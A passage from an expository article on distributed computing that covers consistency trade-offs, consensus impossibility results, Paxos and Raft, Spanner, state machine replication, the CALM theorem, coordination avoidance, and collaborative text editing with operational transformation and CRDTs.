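|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | Replicas behave like one up-to-date copy | Wait for the network | Wait for the network |
| Sequential consistency | Everyone sees changes in the same order, perhaps late | Wait for the network | Immediate |
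| Causal consistency | Nobody sees a reply before the message it answers | Immediate | Immediate |

With sequential consistency, a designer can instead make writes immediate and reads slow. If the link between London and Paris is down for an hour, an operation that waits for the network may take an hour. A phone loses its connection whenever its owner goes through a tunnel, so only immediate operations are much use for a calendar on it. A designer can learn more from this table than from the labels "CP", for systems that give up availability, and "AP", for systems that give up consistency. Kleppmann had objected to those labels in a blog post, *Please stop calling databases CP or AP* (2015).

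### Why one possible crash is enough

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) found in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that nodes can't be sure of reaching consensus even if the network delivers every message exactly once.

In their model, each node starts with a 0 or a 1. All nodes that decide must choose the same value, and both values must be possible outcomes, so a protocol can't simply always pick 0. The system is *asynchronous*, meaning that messages and computation can take any amount of time and that the nodes have no synchronised clocks or time-outs. The theorem states that if even one node might crash, no protocol can guarantee a decision. (It covers protocols that make no random choices.)

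The proof starts by calling a situation *undecided* if the nodes could still end up at either value, depending on what happens next. Some starting situation must be undecided. Suppose three nodes always reach 0 if they start with 000 and always reach 1 if they start with 111. The starts 000, 100, 110 and 111 each differ from the next in one node's value. If every start had a fixed result, the result would switch somewhere along this list, say between 100 and 110, which differ only in the second node's value. But if the second node crashes before it sends anything, the other two are in the same situation from either start, and they must still decide. They would choose the same value both times, so the two starts can't have different fixed results.

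The next step is to show that, for any given message, some order of earlier events lets the nodes receive it and remain undecided. Suppose a message to node P always settled the result, whatever events came before it. Then at some moment, the nodes would settle on one value if the message were delivered immediately, and on the other value if it were delivered after one other event.

If the other event happens at a different node, the two events don't affect each other, so their order can't change the result.

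If the other event also happens at P, P could stop sending messages at that moment. The remaining nodes have to decide without P, because it may have crashed. But P may only be slow, and it may already have processed the two events in either order, and so have settled on either value, before any message about it reached the others. Whichever value they choose could therefore conflict with P's.

So any message can be delivered without settling the result, provided the right events come before it. If the nodes take turns receiving their oldest messages in this way, they can go on forever without deciding, even though every message arrives and no node crashes. The protocol fails only because it had to allow for a crash, which the nodes can't distinguish from a delay.

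This doesn't mean that nodes will usually fail to agree, because the run in the proof needs very unlucky timing at every step. Fischer and colleagues point out that people can still solve such problems in practice, but need either more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. The paper also includes a protocol that always works if a majority of nodes are running at the start and none of them crashes later.

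### Nodes that send false information

A crashed node sends nothing, but a node that fails in other ways may send conflicting messages to different nodes. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes such nodes as traitors in an army. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. With *f* traitors, this takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals, so an army with one traitor needs at least four.

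Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the first must attack, because a loyal commander told him to. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent two different orders. The first lieutenant has the same two messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant has to retreat if the commander ordered him to, so a traitorous commander can make two loyal lieutenants do different things.

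With four generals, each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard and then follows the majority. If the third lieutenant is the traitor and the order was "attack", the first has "attack" from the commander, "attack" from the second lieutenant and perhaps "retreat" from the third. He attacks, and so does the second. If the commander is the traitor and sends "attack", "attack" and "retreat", the three loyal lieutenants pass on what they received, so each has the same three orders and attacks.

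Coping with two traitors takes at least seven generals. If six were enough, three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of two of the six, which is impossible.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three processors can't cope with one faulty processor, although engineers had generally assumed they could. Relaxing the requirement doesn't always help. Lamport and colleagues found that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another need just as many loyal colleagues as generals who must agree exactly. Three generals can cope with one traitor if every general signs his orders and nobody can forge a signature, because a lieutenant can then no longer misreport what the commander said.

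### Majority voting with five nodes

Most working systems assume that nodes may crash but don't send false messages, and they use time-outs to guess which ones have crashed. A guess may be wrong, so the protocol has to keep the record correct even when a node that seemed to have crashed is only slow. It can do this by requiring a majority for every decision, such as three nodes out of five. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one node, so conflicting decisions would require some node to take part in both.

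The best-known protocol of this kind is Paxos, which Lamport (1998) presented as the procedure of a parliament on a Greek island whose members came and went. Many people found it hard to follow, so Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, designed Raft to produce an equivalent result with clearer parts. In Raft, the nodes elect a leader, which puts requests in order in a numbered list called a log.

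Suppose the nodes are A, B, C, D and E, and A is the leader.

1. Ann asks A to book the microscope. A adds the booking to its log and sends it to the others.
2. B and C store it and reply. Three nodes now have the booking, including A, so A treats it as final and tells Ann.
3. Before D and E receive the booking, the network splits. A and B are on one side, and C, D and E are on the other.
4. C, D and E receive nothing more from A. Each waits for a random length of time before standing for election. D stands first and E votes for it, but C refuses because its own log is more up to date than D's. D has two votes, counting its own, and needs three.
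5. C stands in the next round. D and E vote for it, so C becomes the leader and sends them Ann's booking.
6. Ben asks C who has the microscope and gets Ann's name. If he asks A instead, A can't get confirmation from three nodes, so it doesn't answer.

The overlap between majorities protects Ann's booking. Three nodes had it, and electing a leader takes three votes, so at least one voter had the booking and would refuse any candidate without it.

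In the last step, A is running and has received a request but doesn't answer it, so the system is unavailable by Gilbert and Lynch's definition. It still works normally for anyone who can reach C.

The result of Fischer and colleagues still applies to elections. If C and E stand at the same moment, each votes for itself and neither can get three votes. The random waits make a long series of ties very unlikely, but they can't rule out a tie in every round. Paxos makes the same compromise, which The Paper Trail's *Consensus Protocols* (2009) describes as sacrificing termination for correctness.

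A majority protocol with 2*f* + 1 nodes can survive *f* crashes, so five nodes can survive two. If more crash, the service stops, but it doesn't give out conflicting records. *Flexible Paxos* (2016) shows that a decision can be stored on less than a majority of nodes, as long as every group that can elect a leader overlaps with every group that can store a decision. Two storing groups don't have to overlap with each other. With five nodes, a designer could require four for elections and only two for storing each booking, because four plus two is more than five and the groups must therefore share a node. Bookings would then be faster, but after a leader crashed, the system would need all four remaining nodes to elect another.

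### Google's Spanner

Google's Spanner database uses these methods across data centres around the world. It divides its data into groups and keeps replicas of each group in several places, and the replicas vote on every update using Paxos. If a transaction affects several groups, all of them must agree to it. In most databases this kind of agreement makes failures more likely, because every participant has to be running. Spanner reduces that risk because each participant is a Paxos group, which keeps working when a minority of its nodes are down.

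Spanner preserves consistency during a partition. Replicas on the minority side stop accepting updates, though they can often still return the data as it was before the split.

Google nevertheless reported in 2017 that Spanner was available within the company more than 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. Network problems caused 7.6 percent of incidents. Users' mistakes, such as overloading the database, caused 52.5 percent. The two largest outages came from software bugs that affected every replica of a database at once, which voting among replicas can't prevent.

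Chubby, an older Google service, was also built to favor consistency over availability. In one 700-day period it had nine outages of 30 seconds or more, six of them connected with the network. It became so dependable that from 2009 its engineers sometimes shut it down on purpose to find out what else would stop working. By 2017 its average availability was 99.99958 percent, counting only outages of 30 seconds or more.

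These are Google's figures for its own systems, and few organisations could match them, because Google sends Spanner's traffic over a private network, typically with at least three separate fibre connections to each data centre. The network is a bigger problem elsewhere. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* describes network incidents as a major root cause of data-centre outages.

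Spanner uses unusually accurate clocks to put updates in order, but they don't exempt it from the CAP theorem, contrary to what some people thought. Each clock gives a range of times that is certain to include the correct one, and Spanner waits until the whole range has passed before it completes an update. An update that finishes before another starts to commit, even on the other side of the world, therefore gets the earlier timestamp. The waits are short, but consistency still takes time over long distances, since data centres 1,000 miles apart need at least about 10 milliseconds to agree on an update.

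### Changing the specification

These theorems prove that a design for one machine can't simply run on several and keep all its guarantees. They are weaker support for the argument from precedent than they might seem, because they apply to every possible program. Even a complete redesign can't keep replicas linearizable and always available during a partition. Designers have to change the specification, the list of things a system guarantees. How much they then have to rebuild depends on which guarantee they drop and what relied on it.

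Gilbert and Lynch's examples need little rebuilding to change what they guarantee. In the simplest, one central node holds the record, and the others pass on requests and wait for its replies. This is consistent, but a node that is cut off never answers. Gilbert and Lynch make the service available by adding a time-out. If a node gets no reply in time, it answers a read with the latest value it has, or accepts a write and keeps trying to deliver it. The central node and the ordinary path of a request stay much the same.

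The programs that use the service may need more work. If the service keeps consistency, they get the same answers one machine would give, and only have to handle delays and errors. Google judged Spanner's availability partly by whether internal teams wrote code to handle its outages, and found that they relied on it to be running. In the next case, designers went further and ran an unchanged one-machine program on every node.

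If the service gives up consistency, programmers have to list the rules that relied on it, work out which operations could break them, and decide what to do if that happens. On one machine, a bank can keep balances from falling below zero by checking each withdrawal, and the database designer never has to know about the rule. If two replicas can't communicate, each can approve a withdrawal that the balance covers, but the two withdrawals together can make the balance negative.

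Banks do this with cash machines. A machine that loses its connection can still accept deposits, because deposits can't push a balance below zero. It also allows withdrawals up to a limit, perhaps $200. If Ann has $100 and takes out $200, the bank discovers the overdraft when the connection returns and charges her a fee. The bank gives up the rule that balances never fall below zero and accepts a small, limited risk.

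A fee wouldn't help if Ann and Ben both turned up to use the microscope on Friday. Bayou, a research system for computers that were often disconnected, had a calendar for such cases. Until the replicas had exchanged their changes, it used a different colour for bookings that might still conflict.

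## What a one-machine program keeps when it is distributed

Bayou's designers expected replicas to disagree, so they gave the calendar a way to show it. Programs written for one machine have no such feature, and rewriting them takes a lot of work, so many designers tried to hide the network instead. A *remote procedure call* lets a program call a routine on another machine as if it were one of its own, while underlying software sends the message and waits for the reply. By the early 1990s, some designers wanted to go further and let programmers write a whole application without thinking about machines, then decide which parts should run where.

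### Why a remote call can't pass for a local one

In *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994), Waldo, Wyant and colleagues argued that any system built on this idea was "doomed to failure". They named four differences between calling a routine in the same program and calling one on another machine.

The most obvious difference between local and remote calls is latency. A remote call took 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as a local one, so an application that made many small calls between machines would be slow. Memory access also differs, because programs often pass a routine the address of some data instead of the data itself, and that address is not valid on another machine. Waldo and colleagues thought designers might eventually hide both differences. Faster hardware could reduce the delay, and a system that controlled all access to memory could translate the addresses, though programmers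 would have to stop using addresses directly.

"A Note on Distributed Computing" argues that partial failure can't be hidden. If a local routine fails, either the whole program stops or the operating system can find out what happened. If a remote routine doesn't reply, the caller can't tell whether the routine did the work. Concurrency is the fourth difference between local and distributed computing, because requests from several machines arrive in an order that no single operating system controls.

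Suppose Ann's program puts jobs into a queue on another machine. It crashes whenever a reply is late, so she changes it to resend the request until it gets a reply. Now some jobs run three or four times, because the queue had received the first request and only the reply was missing. The queue can't remove the duplicates, since a repeated request looks exactly like a second job. Each request needs an identifying number, but the queue's standard interface has no place for one. Fixing this requires redesigning the interface and changing every program that uses it, not just improving the code behind it.

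Their real example was the Network File System (NFS), made by their own employer, Sun Microsystems. NFS let programs use files on another machine through the ordinary calls for opening, reading and writing a file, so existing programs could run unchanged. On a local disk, an error from one of these calls was rare and usually meant something serious, such as a full disk. With NFS, the machine that held the files could stop responding while the program kept running. The old interface had no good way to express this, so administrators had to choose between two bad ones:

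- With a *soft mount*, the call gave up after a time and returned an error. Programs that made no allowance for such errors could easily corrupt their files. Administrators tried adjusting the time limit and the number of retries, but this didn't solve the problem.
- With a *hard mount*, the call waited until the server came back. This generally protected the files, but the program froze. One crashed server could freeze many workstations, including some that seemed to have nothing to do with it.

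By 1994 almost everyone used hard mounts, and kept soft mounts mainly for files that programs only read.

NFS is awkward evidence for a redesign. It was an added layer that kept old programs running, with occasional freezes, and Waldo and colleagues called it arguably the most successful distributed application anyone had produced. But they argued that it worked only for fairly small groups of machines in one place, with an administrator who could notice a failure and sort out the consequences. They also made an exception for programs that run in separate areas of memory on one machine. Calls between these programs can look much more like local ones, because a single operating system can report what has failed.

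### The same program on every replica

Waldo and colleagues wrote mostly about applications split between machines. Designers can instead copy a whole program onto each machine and add a layer beneath the copies to keep them consistent. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) describes this method, now usually called *state machine replication*. A state machine here is a program that stores data and carries out commands that change the data or produce output.

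Suppose a program manages the laboratory's microscope by storing the current user's name and a waiting list. When someone requests the microscope, the program gives it to them if nobody has it and otherwise adds them to the end of the list. When the user finishes, the first person on the list gets it.

Ann's and Ben's requests may reach London and Paris in different orders, so the layer beneath the program uses a protocol such as Raft to put them in one log, perhaps with Ann's first. Both replicas process the requests in the log's order, so both give Ann the microscope and put Ben on the list. The program is the same one that would run on a single machine, with no code for handling replicas.

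This works under four conditions:

- All the replicas start with the same data.
- Every working replica receives every request.
- They all process the requests in the same order.
- The program is *deterministic*, meaning that its output depends only on the requests and their order.

Some programs need changes to meet the last condition. Schneider describes one that repeatedly reads a sensor and adjusts a device to match. Two replicas might run at slightly different speeds, read different values and send the device different instructions. The remedy is to have a separate program read the sensor and send each reading to the replicas as a request. Programs that consult a clock or pick random numbers need similar changes. Schneider had not yet come across an application that programmers couldn't write cleanly in this form.

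Surviving *t* failures takes *t* + 1 replicas if a failed machine stops and the others can detect that it has. It takes 2*t* + 1 if a failed machine may produce false output, because the correct replicas must outvote the faulty ones. Agreeing on the order of requests may take more machines than this, as it does with majority voting.

Every replica that executes a request repeats the same work, so five machines don't process five times as many changes as one. Each request also has to wait for its place in the log. Lampson (1996), in *How to Build a Highly Available System Using Consensus*, notes that general consensus takes so much work that practical systems reserve it for emergencies. Replication also doesn't protect against bugs that affect every replica, such as those that caused Spanner's two largest outages.

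Designers can avoid some of this work if they know what the commands do. If machines fail only by stopping, a request that only reads data can go to a single replica. Replicas can also process requests in different orders if the order doesn't affect the result. Suppose 100 people each vote once, and a program announces the first candidate to reach 51 votes. At most one candidate can reach 51, so replicas may count the votes in any order. If the target were 50, two candidates could both reach it, and replicas that counted in different orders could announce different winners.

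Replication doesn't fully answer Waldo and colleagues. If Ann's queue ran on five replicas, it would survive a crash, but she could still lose her connection and not know whether the queue had accepted her job. The program on the replicas can stay as it was, but her own program still has to handle network failures.

### Monotone programs and the CALM theorem

The vote count with a target of 51 gives the same answer on every replica without a log. Hellerstein conjectured in 2010 which programs have this property, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues later proved a version of it. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains the result, which is called CALM, for "consistency as logical monotonicity".

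A program *P* is *monotone* if, for any sets of input *S* and *T*,

S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T)

A program is monotone if adding to its input can add to its output but never remove any of it. By the CALM theorem, a program can run consistently on several machines without coordination if and only if it is monotone. "Consistently" means that the program produces the same output however the network delays or reorders messages.

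Finding deadlocks in a database is monotone. A deadlock occurs when, for example, Ann's transaction is waiting for Ben's to release some data and Ben's is waiting for Ann's. One machine may have a record only of Ann's wait, and another only of Ben's. They send each other their records, and the first machine to have both can report the deadlock immediately. A third machine may report more waiting transactions, but these can only reveal more deadlocks and can't rule out the one already found.

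Garbage collection is not monotone. A garbage collector frees memory by deleting objects that no program can reach by following references from a starting point, called the root. Suppose machine 3 stores object 4, has no record of a reference to it, and deletes it. A message may then arrive showing that the root refers to object 1, object 1 to object 3, and object 3 to object 4. Object 4 was reachable after all, but it has already been deleted. To be safe, machine 3 must check with every other machine, before deleting anything, that it has received information about all the references.

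Deadlock detectors search for paths through a network of waiting transactions, and garbage collectors search for paths through a network of references. Once a path forms a deadlock, no later message can make it disappear. An object is garbage if no path reaches it, but a machine can establish that only after confirming that its information about the network is complete.

The same reasoning suggests why the theorem holds. If a program is monotone, each machine can announce results as soon as it finds them, and all the machines will have the same results once they have the same input. If the program isn't monotone, some result follows from a set *S* but not from a larger set *T* that contains it. A machine that has received *S* can't tell whether the rest of *T* is on its way, so it must either announce a result that may be wrong or coordinate by waiting to find out. The full proof also has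 to distinguish coordination from fetching data. Ameloot and colleagues counted a program as coordinating if it must send messages however the data is divided, even when one machine already has all of it.

Monotone programs can stay consistent and available during a network partition. This doesn't contradict the CAP theorem, because CALM doesn't require linearizability.

Programmers can sometimes make a program monotone by rewriting it. Amazon's servers let customers add items to a shopping cart and remove them without the servers coordinating with each other. Removing an item retracts earlier information, but a server can record removals in a second list that, like the list of additions, only grows. A server that processed checkout too early would still miss any changes that arrived later. In a later design, the customer's browser sends a list of all its earlier changes along with the checkout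 request, and the server waits until it has received every change on the list. Hellerstein and Alvaro admit that the theorem does not help programmers find such designs.

People also applied the theorem more widely than its proof allowed. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) points out that the original proof covered only queries in one logical language on one model of a network. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) proves the theorem from a model of distributed computation instead. *Complete CALM* extends it to any specification that says which inputs add to earlier ones and which outputs build on earlier ones.

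In his version, the answer can depend on whether an output is provisional or final. Suppose three people vote, and the first two choose different candidates. A program can safely report "no majority" if everyone treats the report as provisional. If the report is meant to be final, the program must first close the polls, because the third vote could give one candidate a majority.

Hellerstein also uses the theorem to explain state machine replication. A program that overwrites old values isn't monotone in general, but it is monotone when its only input is a log that grows at the end, because a longer log adds new responses without changing earlier ones. The consensus layer that orders the log isn't monotone, since putting Ann's request first rules out putting Ben's first. That layer does all the coordination, so further locks inside the program would only slow it down.

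### Separate changes to one bank account

Many programs can tolerate results that depend on the order of operations, as long as the data never breaks certain rules. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) call such a rule an *invariant* and give a test for whether replicas can keep it without coordination. Two replicas start from the same valid data, each makes changes that leave its own copy valid, and the copies are then merged. If the merged data is always valid, the changes have *invariant confluence*.

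The bank's rule that balances never fall below zero is an invariant. Suppose an account contains $100, and its two replicas merge by combining every deposit and withdrawal that either has recorded.

| Each replica's change | London | Paris | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays out $60 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 − 60 − 60 = −20 |
| Accepts $60 | 100 + 60 = 160 | 100 + 60 = 160 | 100 + 60 + 60 = 220 |

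The withdrawals fail the test, while deposits of any size pass it. (If the replicas merged by keeping only the latest balance, the account would show $40 after the withdrawals, and the bank would have lost track of one of them.)

Bailis and colleagues proved that replicas can keep an invariant, process every valid request without coordination and eventually hold the same data if and only if changes that are valid separately are always valid together, a property called invariant confluence. Each replica then only has to check its own changes. If the changes lack this property, no program can guarantee the invariant during a partition without making somebody wait or refusing a valid request.

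The result depends on the rule and the operation together. If the account had a maximum balance instead of a minimum, withdrawals would be safe and deposits would need coordination. The same is true of rules about other kinds of data:

| Rule | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| No two employees have the same number | Give someone a particular number | No |
| | Give someone any unused number | Yes, if each replica has its own range |
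| Every employee's department exists | Add an employee | Yes |
| | Delete a department | No |
| | Delete a department and everyone in it | Yes |

Even when an operation needs coordination, it may not need it every time. The bank could divide the $100 so that London and Paris can each pay out up to $50 without asking the other. A customer who wants $60 in London then has to wait while London gets $10 of Paris's share.

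Bailis and colleagues examined TPC-C, a standard test that imitates a wholesale supplier's database. Ten of its twelve rules needed no coordination, and the other two required order numbers to run in sequence. The group gave each order a temporary number and assigned the real one at the last moment, on a single server. On eight servers, their prototype handled about 640,000 new orders a second, while the same system with conventional locking levelled off at about 40,000. The gain came from both removing unnecessary locks and changing how the program numbered its orders.

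Invariant confluence protects only the rules that programmers state. A database on one machine can also keep unstated rules by making transactions behave as if they ran one at a time, as long as each transaction respects those rules by itself. Without coordination between replicas, unstated rules don't have this protection, much as the CTSS editor had none once two people could use the same directory. Bailis and colleagues therefore advise programmers who can't list all their rules to keep the one-at-a-time behaviour across all the replicas, which is slower but lets them leave the old transactions as they are.

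## Shared editing with several writers in one document

Two replicas of a bank account can combine Ann's deposit with Ben's because each deposit only adds to a total. Changes to a text are harder to combine because most of them refer to a place in the text, and another writer's change can move that place. An editor for one person doesn't have this problem, because nothing in the document moves between Ann choosing a place and typing there.

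Ellis and Gibbs (1989), in *Concurrency Control in Groupware Systems*, described GROVE, an editor in which several people could change the same outline and see one another's changes almost immediately. They contrasted such systems with databases, which are designed to give each user "the illusion of being the only user". CTSS and IBM's virtual machines were also designed to create that illusion. People using a shared editor, however, need to see what the others are doing.

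Ellis and Gibbs considered locking the text someone was editing, but found no good unit to lock. Locking a whole paragraph keeps other people out of it, while locking single letters creates a lot of extra work for the system. A writer who moved the cursor away to copy a phrase might also return to find the original place locked. They therefore used no locks. Each writer's computer kept its own copy of the text, changed it immediately and then sent the change to the others.

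### One word and two copies

Suppose both copies contain the word "bands". Ann inserts an "r" at position 2 to make "brands". At the same moment, Ben deletes the letter at position 5 to make "band". Each computer then receives the other writer's change and replays it exactly as typed:

| | Ann's copy | Ben's copy |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | bands | bands |
| After the writer's own change | brands | band |
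| After the other writer's change | brans | brand |

Ann's "r" moved the "s" from position 5 to position 6, so on her copy Ben's deletion removes the "d".

A log that put all the changes in one order would make the copies identical, but they could both be wrong. If the log put Ann's change first, everyone would have "brans". If Ann and Ben both deleted the "b", either order would remove the "a" as well. Writers would also not see a change on the screen until it had its place in the log.

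### Operational transformation

Ellis and Gibbs's solution, *operational transformation* (OT), adjusts an incoming change to allow for changes that its writer had not seen. T(o₁, o₂) stands for the version of change o₁ that a computer should carry out if it has already carried out o₂. For a deletion and an insertion, the 1989 rules were:

- T(Delete(p), Insert(q, c)) is Delete(p) if p < q, and otherwise Delete(p + 1).
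- T(Insert(p, c), Delete(q)) is Insert(p, c) if p < q, and otherwise Insert(p − 1, c).

In the example, the rules give these results:

- T(Delete(5), Insert(2, r)) = Delete(6)
- T(Insert(2, r), Delete(5)) = Insert(2, r)

Ann's computer therefore deletes letter 6 of "brands", Ben's inserts an "r" at position 2 of "band", and both copies become "brand".

To find out which changes need adjusting, each computer sends a change together with a count of the changes from each writer that it had already carried out. When Ben's deletion arrives, Ann's computer compares his counts with its own:

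1. If Ben's computer had carried out a change that hers has not yet received, it waits for that change.
2. If the counts are the same, it carries out the deletion as typed.
3. If her computer has carried out changes that Ben's had not, it transforms the deletion against each of them in turn.

For two copies to end up the same, the rules must satisfy this condition for every pair of simultaneous changes:

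o₁ followed by T(o₂, o₁) ≡ o₂ followed by T(o₁, o₂)

The sign ≡ means that the two sequences produce the same text. If two writers insert different letters at the same position, a priority based on the writers' numbers determines which comes first. This arbitration is unlikely to bother either writer if they are only adding separate words.

### Mistakes in the published rules

The 1989 rules fail when an insertion and a deletion are at the same position. Suppose both copies contain "plant". Ann inserts an "e" at position 5 to make "planet", while Ben deletes the "t" at position 5 to make "plan". Ann's computer changes Ben's deletion to Delete(6) and gets "plane". Ben's computer changes Ann's insertion to Insert(4, e) and gets "plaen".

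Ellis and Gibbs had published only an outline of a proof. It left out the cases with deletions, which they expected to be easier. Six years later *A Counterexample to the Distributed Operational Transform* (1995) showed that their algorithm was incorrect. It corrected the algorithm for a restricted kind of network but found no simple correction for the general case.

In *Proving Correctness of Transformation Functions in Real-Time Groupware*, Imine, Molli and colleagues (2003) gave the rules to a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples. Within a few seconds, it found the problem with an insertion and a deletion at the same position. Changing p < q to p ≤ q in the second rule fixes the problem, so both copies of "plant" become "plane".

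The corrected rules still fail with three writers. Suppose everyone has "abc". Ann inserts "x" just before the "b", Carol inserts "y" just after it, and Ben deletes the "b". Carol's computer has her "y" at position 3 when Ann's "x" arrives for position 2, so the "x" goes before the "y", and deleting the "b" leaves "axyc". Ben's computer has already deleted the "b", so it moves Carol's "y" to position 2. Ann's "x" then arrives for position 2, and the two tie. If the rule for ties puts Carol's letter first, Ben ends up with "ayxc".

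With three or more writers and no fixed order of changes, the rules therefore have to satisfy a second condition. Transforming a third change against two others must give the same result whichever of the two came first:

T(o₃, [o₁, T(o₂, o₁)]) = T(o₃, [o₂, T(o₁, o₂)])

Checking this by hand for a simple string of letters means working through 123 cases, and starting again whenever a rule changes. Imine and colleagues reported counterexamples to three published sets of rules. They also proposed their own set, which recorded where each writer had originally typed a letter, and their program accepted it as correct.

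Boucheneb and Imine (2008) used a different kind of automatic check and found that every OT algorithm they examined could leave the copies different when there were more than two sites. In *On Consistency of Operational Transformation Approach*, Randolph, Boucheneb, Imine and colleagues (2013) gave counterexamples showing that the 2003 rules were incorrect, as was an older set that Imine's program had accepted.

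Randolph and colleagues also showed that no rules can satisfy both conditions if an insertion contains only a letter and a position. The example with "abc" suggests why. If Ann typed "x" before the "b" and Carol typed "y" after it, "x" should come first, but if their positions were reversed, "y" should. After Ben's deletion, both cases consist of Insert(2, x) and Insert(2, y), so a rule based only on these operations must get one of them wrong.

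Designers have found two ways around this. One is to keep a marker, called a tombstone, wherever someone has deleted a letter, so the computer still has a record of what was on either side. *Proving correctness of transformation functions in collaborative editing systems* reports that rules of this kind satisfy both conditions. The other is to have a central server put the changes in one order. Some designs with a server need to satisfy only the first condition. Google Docs uses a server-based OT algorithm called Jupiter.

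### An identifier for every letter

A position in a text changes whenever someone types before it. *Conflict-free replicated data types* (CRDTs) avoid positions by giving every letter a permanent identifier. More generally, a CRDT is a data structure designed so that simultaneous changes have the same result in any order, which means the copies need no coordination.

Suppose the letters of "bands" have these identifiers:

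b 10, a 20, n 30, d 40, s 50

Ann's computer gives her new "r" a number between 10 and 20, such as 15. Ben's computer sends an instruction to delete letter 50. Whichever change a computer receives first, it ends up with:

b 10, r 15, a 20, n 30, d 40

Neither change needs adjusting, because the "s" is still letter 50 after Ann has typed. The identifiers must be unique, so a real system has to make sure that letters typed by two people in the same gap don't both get 15.

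*Data Consistency for P2P Collaborative Editing* (Oster, Urso and colleagues, 2006) presented the first CRDT for shared text. It aimed to let people edit together on any number of computers without a central server. But each letter needs its own identifier, and early versions used hundreds of bytes of memory per letter.

Gentle and Kleppmann (2024) measured the performance of both designs in *Collaborative Text Editing with Eg-walker*. Even the best CRDTs they tested used more than ten times as much memory as OT while someone was viewing or editing a document. OT needs only the text until it merges simultaneous changes, but then it has to transform each of one writer's changes against each of the other's. If Ann and Ben each make 10,000 changes offline, merging them takes at least 100 million transformations.

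Their own algorithm, Eg-walker, stores every change as the writer typed it, along with a record of which earlier changes the writer had seen. During ordinary editing it keeps only the text in memory. When it has to merge simultaneous changes, it builds a temporary CRDT, uses it to work out the new positions, and then discards it. The work grows in proportion to *n* log *n* instead of *n*². For Ann and Ben's 10,000 changes, *n* log *n* is about 130,000 (with logarithms to base 2), though each step takes more than one simple operation.

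The difference was largest for a file that 299 people had edited, often on separate branches. OT took an hour to merge the file's history and used 6.8 gigabytes of memory at its peak. Eg-walker merged it in 24 milliseconds. During ordinary editing, Eg-walker used between a tenth and a hundredth of the memory of the best CRDT, but while merging it temporarily used about as much as a CRDT, and sometimes twice as much.

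Eg-walker's designers produced these results, wrote the OT program they compared it with, and collected the test documents because no standard set existed. Google Docs users wouldn't encounter the hour-long merge, because server-based OT doesn't support that pattern of branches and wasn't included in the test. When writers took turns, OT was as fast as Eg-walker. Gentle and Kleppmann think most documents are written this way, though they call their evidence anecdotal.

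### Adding writers to Microsoft Word

OT and CRDTs require an editor that can send each change to other computers and carry out the changes it receives. Microsoft Word originally had no such feature, and outside researchers couldn't rewrite it. *Leveraging single-user applications for multi-user collaboration* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2004) presented CoWord, an add-on that let people edit one document together over the internet while each used an ordinary copy of Word. *Transparent adaptation of single-user applications for multi-user real-time collaboration* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2006) described a general method for converting programs in this way without changing their source code.

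CoWord relied on Word's *application programming interface* (API), a set of commands through which other programs can read and change an open document. Suppose Ann adds a row to a table while Ben is typing in the paragraph above it:

1. CoWord works out what Ann has done and translates it into simple operations that OT can transform, such as inserting something at a position. Word's API has its own ways of referring to parts of a table, so CoWord has to convert them into the kind of position that OT uses.
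2. Ann's computer sends these operations to Ben's, which transforms them to allow for what Ben has typed.
3. CoWord on Ben's computer translates the results back into API commands, and Ben's copy of Word adds the row.

Beaudouin-Lafon (2025) lists screen sharing and taking turns as typical ways of sharing a program written for one user. CoWord, a layer added to an editor people already knew, gave them more freedom by letting everyone type at once.

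The work went into the translation, and each new feature added to it. Tables needed their own techniques. To show where another writer was pointing, the designers had to extend OT with a new operation that kept the pointer beside the right text as the document changed. *Sharing semi-heterogeneous single-user editors for real-time group editing* argues that translating operations this way takes a lot of work and breaks easily. It proposes comparing the text before and after each change instead, which only requires an editor to report its text and accept new text. But the paper is promoting a competing method, and its prototype worked with text editors such as GVim, which have much less to translate than Word.

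CoWord also couldn't go beyond what Word's API allowed. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2007), three of whom had helped design CoWord, warned in *API Design Recommendations for Facilitating Conversion of Single-user Applications into Collaborative Applications* that a poor API can make a conversion difficult, inefficient or impossible. CoWord's method didn't change the original program, but it worked only if the program's makers had already provided the right commands. Microsoft has since built shared editing into Word itself, and according to Gentle and Kleppmann, Microsoft Office uses OT for it.

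### Identical copies and agreed text

With the corrected rules, Ann and Ben both end up with "plane". The editor has met its guarantee, since the copies are identical and each contains both writers' changes, but Ann wanted "planet" and Ben wanted "plan".

Making copies identical is a weak requirement by itself. Gentle and Kleppmann point out that any fixed calculation meets it, as long as every computer applies it to the same set of changes. Even a program that always showed a blank page would meet it. Useful editors therefore guarantee more. Eg-walker, for example, puts letters where their writers meant them to go, and if two people type at the same place, it keeps each person's text together instead of mixing the letters.

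These extra guarantees work well when the changes are compatible. In one of Gentle and Kleppmann's examples, one person changes "hi" to "hey" while another capitalises the "h", and the merged text is "Hey". But suppose a document says "We will meet on Friday." Ann replaces "Friday" with "Monday" while Ben replaces it with "Tuesday". Eg-walker deletes "Friday" once and keeps both new words, so everyone sees the same result, either "We will meet on MondayTuesday." or "We will meet on TuesdayMonday." Ellis and Gibbs mention a similar conflict, where one person deletes a sentence while another inserts a word into it. If the editor transforms these changes letter by letter, the new word remains where the sentence used to be.

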